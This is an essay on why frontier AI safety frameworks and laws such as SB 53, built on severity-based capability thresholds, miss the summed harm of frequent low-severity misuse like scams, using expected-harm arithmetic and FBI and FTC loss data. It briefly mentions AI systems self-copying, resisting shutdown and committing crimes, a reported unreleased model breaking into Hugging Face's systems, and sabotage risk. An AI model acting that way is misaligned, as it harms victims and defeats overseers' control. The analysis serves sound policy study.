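# Why AI safety thresholds based on severity miss frequent, low-severity misuse

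## Severity, volume and expected harm

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models names the severe harms its models might help to cause, describes how it will test for them, and commits to a response if a model turns out to be capable enough. Examples of these harms are a biological weapon made by an amateur and a cyberattack on a power grid. Much of the misuse that people already report is less severe, such as scam messages, sexualized fake images of real people, and false bug reports that volunteers have to read. Each of these acts falls far below the level at which a framework applies, but there are a great many of them. Working out whether their total harm can exceed the expected harm of a rare catastrophe takes only simple arithmetic, but the numbers needed are much harder to obtain.

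### How a frontier safety framework works

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt once the developer judges that a model has it. The wording differs between companies, but the thresholds typically concern outcomes such as mass deaths and losses in the billions.

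The policies follow the structure "if the model can do X, then we do Y". A developer identifies a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, then builds tests for the ability this would require. If a model shows that ability, the developer tightens security to prevent theft of the model's parameters and adds safeguards against misuse. If those protections aren't ready, most of the policies call for holding back the release, and eight of the twelve also set conditions for stopping development.

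Seven of the policies include a commitment to draw out the model's full ability, so that tests don't underestimate it. Testers look for the best performance they can get on the most dangerous task. This peak-capability test has the same result whether people later use the ability once or a million times.

Lawmakers have adopted the same structure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

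Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) share the aims of the if-then approach but criticize it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They point out that a developer who never measures risk cannot know how much a safeguard reduces it, or whether the safeguard is enough.

### Expected harm

Measuring risk means estimating how often something happens as well as how bad it is. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula for AI misuse:

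Expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year (volume), P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by one success (severity). An analyst makes the calculation for each type of attack, adds the results, and subtracts the harm that attackers would have done without AI to find the harm that AI adds. Murray and colleagues split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year, so volume can rise because there are more attackers or because each one makes more attempts.

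A hypothetical example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that does $100 billion of damage. Suppose also that fraudsters use it for 100,000 scam attempts a year, 2% of which succeed, and that each victim loses $5,000.

| Case | Attempts a year (N) | Chance of success (P) | Harm per success (h) | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
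| Rare catastrophe | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |
| Scams | 100,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $10 million |
| Scams, tripled | 300,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $30 million |

The first two rows have the same total. In the third, fraudsters make three times as many attempts, which triples the cost, but the worst single act the model enables is unchanged.

Both harms average $10 million a year, but the losses are spread very differently over time. The scams cost close to $10 million every year. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the annual total will almost always be within $500,000 of that. The catastrophe costs nothing in nearly every year, and there is a 99% chance that a whole century passes without it. The estimate of scam losses is therefore easier to check. One year of good data would expose a bad estimate, while a hundred years without a catastrophe would hardly help to decide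 whether its annual chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

The catastrophe's annual probability has to come from modelling and expert judgement, and the comparison is very sensitive to it. At 1 in 1,000, its expected cost is $100 million a year, far more than that of the scams; at 1 in 100,000, it is $1 million. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield only a very broad plausible range. So the formula doesn't establish that small harms generally outweigh large ones, but it does show which quantities determine the answer.

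It also needs countable incidents. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also multiply frequency, probability and magnitude, but they do not claim that their version applies to diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as labor market disruption.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds, which people often confuse. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, a risk threshold might state that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount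 of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold names something the model can do and does not include a likelihood.

Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk because risk also depends on the number of malicious actors, their resources, their willingness to act and society's preparedness. In the formula, a capability test is relevant to h and part of P, but has little to do with N.

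They still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because data from past incidents are scarce and a company that must stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They propose using risk thresholds to set the capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model the paths from capability to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would pass the limit. A risk threshold can measure very different dangers in one unit, so it would also help a company spend its safety effort consistently across them.

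That procedure allows for counting volume. A risk model for fraud with a realistic N could put the threshold for writing scam messages quite low, but the companies' published policies do not go this far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored that year's twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that none expressed the company's risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring conditions outside the model, such as what attackers can do and how cheaply they can access its abilities.

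Moving to risk thresholds, however, would not solve the problem by itself. Regulators in other industries usually apply their limits on group deaths to a single event. A limit of that kind would miss 100,000 scams, just as a capability threshold does, because it would apply to each scam separately. Only a limit on the yearly total would catch them. Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly totals with the $1 billion figure in California's law, which applies to a single incident. They use the figure as a rough yardstick and caution that a yearly total above it does not mean that anyone has crossed the legal threshold.

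Some regulators also treat large accidents as a greater concern than small ones with the same expected harm. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear rule, under which the tolerable yearly probability is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so the expected deaths the rule permits fall as accidents get larger. By this reasoning, the $100 billion event deserves much more concern than the scams in the table. There are decent grounds for this view, since a society can absorb a steady loss more easily than a sudden enormous one. But such a rule only gives large accidents more weight, and is no reason to ignore small harms.

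### Why a maximum does not determine a sum

The problem extends beyond the scam example. A peak-capability test estimates the severity of the worst harmful act a model could perform or help with, whereas aggregate harm is the sum of the harm from every attempt anyone makes. The largest term in a sum doesn't determine the total, so two models with the same worst act can differ in total harm by any factor.

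The maximum harm per act limits total harm only for a known number of successful acts, N. If no act can cost more than $5,000, a thousand successes cost at most $5 million and a million cost at most $5 billion. A low result on a peak-capability test is therefore reassuring about total harm when attempts are few, but the test does not measure the number of attempts.

How a developer releases a model also affects expected harm, even when the model itself stays the same. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model does twice as much harm when anyone can download its parameters as when the public can only reach it through the developer's service, and almost none if it never leaves the company. These multipliers are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that wider access increases harm. The model would get the same score on a test of its peak ability in all three cases.

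Anterola and colleagues' illustrative breakdown of world cybercrime includes 80 million phishing attempts a year, with a 10% success rate and $10,000 lost per success, for a total of $80 billion. It also includes 12 attempts a year at compromise on a national scale, with the same success rate and $10 billion lost per success, for a total of $12 billion. A category can therefore have the larger total loss even when each success does a millionth of the damage. The comparison isn't evidence that phishing actually costs more, because the rows were fitted to add up to $500 billion.

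A defender of capability tests might answer that ability and volume are linked. A model that can carry out an attack from start to finish also makes each attempt cheaper, so a high score on a hard task could be a sign that N is about to rise. Murray and colleagues studied a similar question by asking nine cybersecurity experts to consider a model that could solve given benchmark tasks. The experts estimated how many criminals would use it to attempt ransomware attacks on smaller firms, how often they would try, how likely they were to succeed and how much the victims would lose. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of this may be an artifact, as the researchers note, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a head count has no such limit. When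 a language model played the experts, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Ability and volume may well be linked, but at present we have to rely on expert guesses to get from a test score to an estimate of volume.

Other research in this area does not estimate volume. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) divides a cyberattack on a large corporation into six steps, of which the first two are the number of attackers and their attempts per year. But the experts in the study used benchmark results to estimate the chance of success at one later step. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has a score called "expected harm", which multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the rated severity of the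 answers. The score is in rubric points per query, so it would be the same whether a model received one such request a year or a billion.

### What an estimate of volume would require

Estimating N requires knowing how people use a model, what each attempt costs them, and how many people are trying. No single party has all this information. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on the number and motives of malicious actors. Attackers hold most of the information about costs, since they also pay for accounts, phone numbers and people to move the money.

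Public data on attacks is sparse. Murray and colleagues found that criminals publish little about their campaigns and that what they do reveal typically concerns successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report the attacks they notice. Loss statistics can show roughly what a crime cost last year (N × P × h), but they do not separate the number of attempts from the success rate. A forecast for a new model requires separate estimates of the two, because AI may increase either one without changing the other.

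A pre-release test cannot measure any of this. The model has no customers yet, so there is no usage to count, and no attacker has decided whether it is worth paying for. Testers can record the computing cost of a single run, but not how many runs people will pay for after release. Repeating the test after release only measures the same ability again. The relevant evidence builds up in account logs and abuse reports while the product is running, and it goes to the trust-and-safety team, which enforces the company's rules for customers. Those logs do not exist for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

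## What company frameworks and statutes count as catastrophic

The trust-and-safety team has most of the evidence on volume because the frameworks apply only to much graver outcomes, though how grave depends on the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such figures and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms advanced AI could do, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

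Both companies accept that smaller harms matter. OpenAI says its other safety work covers them, and that it set its threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic addresses smaller harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

OpenAI's definition doesn't require the damage to come from one event. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage could come from a single financial crash or from many millions of thefts. In one area, OpenAI explicitly considers the combined harm of many crimes. It is researching whether a model could copy itself, resist shutdown and commit crimes that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". This category covers crimes committed by a self-sustaining AI system, and OpenAI has no equivalent for the same crimes committed by thousands of people who each use the model a little.

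### Scale in the cyber thresholds

Of the published thresholds, those for hacking come closest to measuring volume. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High level, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's concern is that a larger volume of existing attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. In the formula, that larger volume is a rise in N, which could happen without any single attack becoming more destructive.

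The tests, however, measure technical skill. Both of OpenAI's examples involve breaking into computers, but a romance scammer who sends a million messages doesn't need to do that, because the victims hand over the money themselves. The main limit on the scam is the labor of writing to people, and a model could do that work while scoring far below High on a hacking test.

OpenAI also considers scale when it judges the safeguards for a model rated High. For example, a company team can argue that its monitors will catch malicious users before they do harm on an "unacceptable scale". That could in principle cover small harms that add up, but OpenAI doesn't say what scale is unacceptable. It requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, calls this standard "super vague".

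The Critical level puts more emphasis on novelty than on volume. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI reasons that novel operations are generally the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach this level. The company was already rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made that decision public in August, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

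OpenAI has a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which divides cyber ability into three tiers. The middle tier repeats the wording about bottlenecks and includes models that can "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks". The lowest tier includes models that give attackers material help with known methods, and one of its examples is a campaign against several organizations at once. Ordinary cybercrime is therefore a sign of the least dangerous kind of model, and the tier would stay the same however many such campaigns criminals ran.

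Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to the formula. Anterola and colleagues quote the September 2025 version, under which a model reaches the threshold if it gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm includes volume by definition, but the words "high impact" seem to limit the calculation to individually large attacks, which would leave out large numbers of small ones. Anterola and colleagues class this as a threshold on outcomes and OpenAI's as a threshold on abilities, and note that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold.

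Google's February 2025 version had a more concrete test, based on whether a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Cost is one of the main influences on how many attacks criminals attempt. Google later dropped that test, which was the part of the threshold most closely tied to volume, although it also applied only to high-impact attacks.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version described models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but Anthropic said that the exact threshold was unclear, and it removed the category in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues note that the company still tests for cyber ability, but the policy does not commit it to apply safeguards in response to any result. Anthropic does, however, cover cyber offense, with tiers of ability, in a separate framework that it wrote to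 comply with California's law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also includes cyber risk among the four catastrophic risks it proposes for regulation.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how people use AI systems. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, because such systems might be in a position to commit sabotage. Anthropic wrote it with AI companies and governments in mind, and the harm it addresses is still a global catastrophe. But a model could cross this threshold because people had started using it differently, even if its abilities had not changed. A threshold for fraud would also need to take changes in use into account.

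Meta came closest to including fraud. Its February 2025 framework listed widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale scams as a catastrophic cyber outcome, so frameworks of this kind can cover mass fraud. xAI's draft from the same month was more typical. It focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure.

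### The Frontier Model Forum's four criteria

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains why members restrict their frameworks to a few risks. The Forum considers the frameworks most useful for risks with four features: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. Fraud and sexualized images of real people fit some of these features better than one might expect.

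Heightened marginal risk means that a model adds real danger and isn't just an equally effective alternative to existing tools such as search engines. The Forum's example is a model that lets unskilled people build chemical weapons that previously only well-resourced states could make. Swindlers wrote convincing messages long before language models existed, which counts against including fraud. But a model that writes only as well as a human swindler, at a hundredth of the cost, is a hundred times as effective per dollar. Under OpenAI's version of the criterion, an outcome is "net new" if nobody could have achieved it at that scale, or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021, so cheap mass fraud might well qualify. There is a good case that sexualized images qualify under either version, because making a convincing fake used to take skill and time, and a model lets people with neither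 do it.

The Forum describes catastrophic severity and scale as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It compares this with the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. A single scam clearly wouldn't meet the Forum's description, but a year of scams might. The Forum's wording doesn't forbid adding them up, although the official definitions it cites for comparison concern single events. Images are harder to judge because there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on the harm they cause. They would count as severe harm to many people only if the harm to each victim is severe, and the Forum doesn't say how to decide that.

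Credibility requires a believable path from the model to extreme harm, even if that harm is unlikely. The Forum concedes that developers have little evidence about such paths and must avoid too much speculation. Fraud and fake images don't raise this problem because they already have victims. The only question is whether their harm is "extreme", which again depends on whether one counts a single incident or the total.

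Fraud most clearly fails the Forum's criteria of velocity and irreversibility. The Forum is concerned with harm that could be instantaneous or permanent, and that might come with too little warning for a developer to react. Losses from fraud build up over months. Victims complain, and a company can close accounts or change the model while the total is still growing. Fake images are a mixed case. Within hours of being posted, an image can spread too widely to remove, so the harm to the person shown is both fast and permanent. But the total number of images grows only while the tool is available, and the company can withdraw it.

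This last criterion is also the best reason for keeping the frameworks narrow. A developer that cannot undo a harm has to prevent it, which may mean holding back a model that has many good uses. That is a drastic response to scam messages, which the company can watch for and block after release. The Forum adds that many developers already have broader policies for other risks, and that the frameworks are an extra layer for risks that ordinary risk management may not handle adequately. This argument is about which remedy suits which harm, so it can be right even if the small harms add up to more. But it assumes that someone can watch for misuse after release, which isn't true of an open-weight model.

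The Forum's other reasons are less convincing for these cases. It argues that governments generally acknowledge catastrophic risks, while culture may shape how people see other AI risks. That is a fair point about political speech and perhaps some kinds of imagery, but fraud is a crime practically everywhere. The Forum also says that sorting risks by severity and scale helps organizations allocate resources in proportion to likelihood and impact. Taken literally, that principle would favor counting frequent small harms, since they are almost certain to occur.

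OpenAI also requires that a risk be measurable, a criterion not on the Forum's list. A risk is measurable if the company can build capability tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Mass fraud can hardly meet this criterion, because its total harm depends mainly on volume. A company that applies the criterion strictly will therefore exclude mass fraud as unmeasurable, and may never consider how much damage the fraud does.

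### California and New York

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company frameworks were a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 sets a much lower bar than OpenAI does. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, but it counts only harm "arising from a single incident".

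| Definition | People harmed | Economic damage | Limited to one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No figure | No figure | Not stated |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |

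California's monetary threshold is at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's. If each scam victim loses $5,000, as in the earlier example, total losses would pass California's threshold at slightly more than 200,000 victims and OpenAI's at tens of millions. A nationwide wave of fraud could affect 200,000 people in a year. But if each scam counts as a separate incident, none would reach even a $10 million threshold.

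It is unclear how much one "incident" covers. If a single gang used one model to run the same scheme against 200,000 people, a state lawyer might argue that the whole campaign was one incident. Nobody could plausibly argue that in the more typical case, where thousands of unrelated swindlers use the same model.

The legal definitions cover theft only narrowly. In the document it wrote to comply with SB 53, OpenAI lists autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it as a form of loss of control. This category could include an AI system that stole money on its own initiative, but not a person's use of the system to steal, because the person is in control throughout.

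According to Anterola and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

SB 53 also gives the frameworks legal force. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic said that developers would have to "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". Developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The penalty for breaking commitments doesn't apply to harms that a developer never promised to address, so a company whose framework contains no commitment on fraud can't breach it by ignoring fraud.

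Because California can penalize a company for breaking any commitment in its framework, a cautious legal department might prefer to keep the document close to the statutory minimum. It is hard to tell how strong this effect is, but OpenAI and Anthropic both now keep a compliance document separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic says it wants its own policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that it will address legal requirements elsewhere. Neither arrangement is improper, and a separate policy lets a company go beyond the law. But if a company made a voluntary commitment on small harms, that commitment could sit outside the document California enforces.

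### The EU Code of Practice

European rules are less closely tied to a single event. Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for an imaginary developer, based on the Code and also drawing on SB 53. The developer looks for any risk of significant harm to society, including harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The framework sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars and does not require the harm to come from one incident.

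The mention of fundamental rights matters for sexualized images because a developer could treat a large number of violations of privacy and dignity as a serious risk without first converting them into money. Developers must always assess four risks (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and must also consider others. When choosing the others, METR's imaginary developer looks at the potential for significant impact at scale. The August 2025 version of the example also listed the number of users as a factor, which is about as close as any of these documents comes to N.

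The cyber category covers risks from "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including risks that arise when a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors. "Large-scale" could mean one enormous attack or many small ones. Lower barriers mainly increase the number of attackers, which supports counting many small attacks. However, the word "sophisticated" suggests a narrower reading, because most phishing is not sophisticated.

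METR's attempt to turn this category into a threshold has the same problem as the company frameworks. Its sample tier is for a model that can carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR justifies the tier by the danger that automation would increase the frequency and scale of attacks and overwhelm defenders. But its proposed test is whether the model can solve, half of the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. A model that could only do five-minute tasks, at almost no cost, would fall well below this tier but might still add more to the total number of attacks than a model that passes. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the example isn't necessarily its idea of a good framework.

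Harmful manipulation is the category that could most easily cover aggregate harm. METR defines it as using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to strategically distort the behavior or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. Mass fraud uses all three methods, so a developer could reasonably include it. OpenAI reads the category more narrowly, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion.

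OpenAI has written tiers of ability for its other three categories, cyber offense, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than tests before release. That is sensible, because the harm depends heavily on how many people a campaign reaches. But until there are tiers for manipulation, no test result on it can move a model into a higher tier and delay its release.

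## Reported losses from fraud and cybercrime in 2025

A limit on the yearly total of small harms would require someone to calculate that total. In the United States, the best-known source of figures is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people filed 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and reported losing $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI had combined losses of $893 million.

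### What makes up the FBI's total

The mean loss per complaint is about $20,700, so about 48,000 complaints of that size add up to $1 billion, California's threshold for a single incident. The FBI receives that many complaints every two and a half weeks. Reported losses for the year total about 21 times the threshold.

Single thefts of that size do happen. In February 2025, the FBI publicly attributed a $1.5 billion hack of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, to North Korea. That theft equals the losses from about 72,000 average complaints, and the total losses from all complaints that year were almost 14 times as large.

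Few victims lose an amount close to the mean. In 2024, only about 256,000 of nearly 860,000 complaints involved a loss of money, according to *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a technical report from GovAI. The mean also varies widely between types of crime.

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
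| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |
| Any that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

Investment fraud accounts for 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. Phishing is the most common complaint but accounts for only 1% of losses. That 1% probably understates its importance, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, and a phishing message is often the first step in a theft that the FBI would list under another type.

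Fraud makes up 85% of reported losses. About 2.5% comes from the five crime types that the FBI groups as cyber threats: ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets and SIM swaps (taking over someone's phone number). The true share for hacking is certainly higher, because the ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business and repair costs, some victims report no amount, and a business email fraud can begin with a hacked account.

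Dollar losses are also a poor measure of some of the worst cases. More than 11,000 people under 20 reported sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, and their losses averaged about $115 each. FBI agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and referred 38 of them for suicide intervention.

### Why the AI figure is neither a floor nor a ceiling

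AI-related complaints account for about 2% of all complaints and 4% of reported losses. SecureWorld, in *FBI* (2026), called the $893 million in AI-related losses "a floor, not a ceiling". The true figure is probably higher because someone who receives a fluent message from a stranger usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and many victims never complain to the FBI.

The FBI labels any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence "AI related", so the $893 million is not a measure of the harm AI caused. A complaint about a fake fund that advertised AI trading would count, even if the swindlers wrote every message by hand. Where criminals did use AI, a complaint form cannot show whether they would have stolen the same money without it.

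Estimates of how much AI added to these losses vary widely with the assumptions used. If criminals used AI in 30% of the losses reported to the FBI, and a fifth of those losses would not have happened without it, AI added about $1.25 billion. If they used it in 10%, and one-twentieth of those losses depended on it, AI added about $100 million. Neither pair of assumptions is absurd, and the FBI's figure lies between the two results.

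Losses were $632 million in investment complaints that mention AI and more than $8 billion in all investment complaints. The FBI takes this gap to show that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because it would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the other cases.

The mean loss in complaints that mention AI is nearly twice the overall mean. About two-thirds of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, because investment fraud, which causes very large losses, makes up 19% of the AI-related complaints and only 7% of the total. Outside investment fraud, the mean is about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for complaints in general. Within investment fraud, the gap is wider, at about $145,000 against $118,500. AI might have helped scammers take the extra money, or victims of the more elaborate frauds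 might have had more occasion to notice or mention AI.

There is no trend to consult either, because the FBI did not record references to AI in earlier years.

### Adjusting for victims who don't report

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, counts fraud losses separately from the FBI. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, up from more than $12 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so its total may overlap with the FBI's, and adding the two could count some losses twice.

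The FTC has also tried to account for unreported losses. Its upper estimate of total losses for 2024 is $195.9 billion, almost 16 times what consumers reported that year. In *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), the FTC estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, depending on the method. That is about 4 to 34 times the $2.4 billion they reported.

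The range is so wide because a small change in the assumed reporting rate has a large effect. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, law enforcement agencies believe that between 2% and 6.7% of victims report their losses. If the reported losses are typical, the true total is between about 15 times the reported one, at a 6.7% reporting rate, and 50 times, at 2%. But someone who loses $500,000 has a much stronger reason to contact the authorities than someone who loses $50, so applying a single multiplier to every loss probably gives too high a total. This matters more as the largest losses grow, and the FTC says that losses above $100,000 account for much of the recent rise.

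In *The Scam Economy*, the Consumer Federation of America multiplies the FBI's total for 2025 by a single factor of 7.1 to estimate losses of $148.2 billion. Its press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which is roughly 7.1 times the $893 million the FBI reports for complaints that mention AI. The $148.2 billion already includes that amount, because those complaints are part of the FBI's total. The calculation also assumes that victims who mention AI are as likely to report as anyone else, and there is no obvious evidence for this.

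Federal agencies don't seem close to agreeing on a better estimate. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, has recommended that they develop a government-wide estimate and a definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations, and the FTC neither agreed nor disagreed with those addressed to it.

### How GovAI reached $500 billion

Surveys of large random samples can avoid part of the reporting problem because they include victims who never complained to anyone. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime and built their own, mainly from two surveys, as a baseline for judging how much harm AI might add. Their estimate covers hacking and online fraud. It includes money that criminals took, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on prevention, but excludes stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and psychological harm.

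Their estimate for businesses starts with a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous 12 months, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files. For that group, the worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three numbers and converting to dollars gives about $726 per firm surveyed, including firms that lost nothing.

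Lukosiute and colleagues then multiply this figure by 3 to cover incidents other than the worst one, by 1.4 million for the number of British firms with employees, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 because the world economy is about 32 times the size of Britain's. The product is about $175 billion, which they round up to $200 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that their multiplier of 3 is a guess. Firms that had noticed any attack experienced about 20 a year on average. If all the harm came from the worst one, the world total would be about $60 billion, and if all 20 were equally bad, it would be about $1.2 trillion. They argue that the truth is closer to the lower figure because a few bad incidents probably cause most of the damage, and that seems right. Fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees gave cost data, so the average could depend heavily on whether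 the sample included a giant employer. The British government warns against extrapolating from these costs.

The estimate for individuals starts with a 2020 survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, who asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six crimes, including card fraud, undelivered goods and extortion. Multiplying the mean loss from each crime by the share of people affected, then adding up the results, gives $49 per adult per year. This figure is then adjusted for inflation, divided by the six crimes' share of all cybercrime against individuals, and scaled up to the American population and then the world.

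The published table is inconsistent in the second of these steps. It lists the share as 14%, but the formula beside it divides by 30%. Dividing by 14% instead would more than double the result.

| Step | Six crimes are 30% of the total | Six crimes are 14% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss per adult from the six crimes | $49 | $49 |
| Adjusted for inflation (× 1.25) | $61 | $61 |
| Divided by the share covered | $204 | $438 |
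| Times 267 million American adults | $55 billion | $117 billion |
| Times 3.8 for the world economy | $207 billion | $444 billion |

The result printed in the table is $240 billion, which matches neither column, and the final estimate uses $200 billion. Using 14% would raise the overall total from $500 billion to roughly $740 billion.

It isn't obvious which share is right. The 30% comes from FBI complaints in 2019, close to the date of the survey. The 14% comes from complaints in 2024, after investment and cryptocurrency fraud had grown enormously. The 14% share makes sense if losses from the six crimes kept pace with inflation while other crimes grew faster. But both shares count complaints, not money, and the crimes outside those six tend to involve larger losses. In the FBI's 2025 figures, the corresponding crime types account for only about 5% of reported losses, and dividing by 5%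 would give about $1.2 trillion. That is probably far too high, because victims of card fraud usually go to their bank, which makes FBI complaints a poor measure of card fraud.

Card and bank fraud also accounts for $38 of the $49. About 1% of the sample, or roughly a hundred people, reported losing money this way, with a mean loss of about $3,500. About $160 billion of the world total therefore depends on what roughly a hundred Americans remembered losing in 2020. A few very large losses could have changed that figure substantially.

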